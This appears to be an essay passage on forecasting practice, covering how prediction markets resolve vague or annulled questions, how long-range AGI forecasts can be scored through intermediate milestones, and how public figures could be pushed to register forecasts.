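Strict criteria can produce an answer that almost everyone thinks is wrong. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that this is not uncommon on Metaculus, and Polymarket's Olympiad market supports the complaint. The commenter adds that many people would never ask a question if every platform demanded such precision. Vague questions have a worse problem, though, because their forecasts can't be interpreted even before the outcome is known. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who was asked about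 an "AI-created song" gave probabilities from 5% to 80%, depending on what would count. The best compromise is the one used for Metaculus' strong AGI question, which has a separate Manifold market on whether the result matched what people had meant. Casual questions can stay vague as long as nobody uses them as a track record.

A forecast about 2040 also can't be scored for 14 years, and ambiguity grows with the wait, according to the post on specification problems. Forecasters can shorten the wait by registering what they expect along the way. Suppose one person expects AGI around 2030 and gives some 2027 milestone a 60% chance, while another expects AGI around 2045 and gives the same milestone 20%. If it happens, the evidence favors the first view by three to one. This works only if the probabilities for the milestone follow from the views about AGI, which was the difficulty in Christiano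 and Yudkowsky's bet. Early scores may also leave the largest disagreements unsettled, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

Annulment can hide misses, particularly if the person who annuls a question has also forecast on it. But it is sometimes the fairest outcome, because judges who could never annul would have to invent answers. Platforms should therefore keep annulled forecasts on display with the score that each possible outcome would have given. A forecast of 80% would appear as 0.04 for "yes" and 0.64 for "no". Readers could then see whether most of a forecaster's annulled questions would have been misses on the plainest reading. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests resolving to a probability instead, so that an event that three-quarters happened pays 75% to those who bet on "yes". That keeps the forecast in the record but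 requires the same judge to make a finer judgement.

The hardest objection to answer is that public figures have little reason to register their forecasts. They get attention at once from a bold, vague forecast and can usually defend it later. Registering a forecast would bring them less attention and a real chance of a recorded miss. Medical researchers had similar incentives, and registering trials became common only after leading journals began in 2005 to refuse trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients.

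AI forecasts have no equivalent of those journals, but interviewers, conference organizers and investors could ask for a probability, a date and a judge before they repeat a claim. For example, an interviewer could quickly have asked Amodei whose code he meant and who would count it. If a forecaster refuses to answer, someone else can publish an interpretation and invite corrections before the deadline. The forecaster could reject it afterwards, but would have to explain why they hadn't objected earlier.
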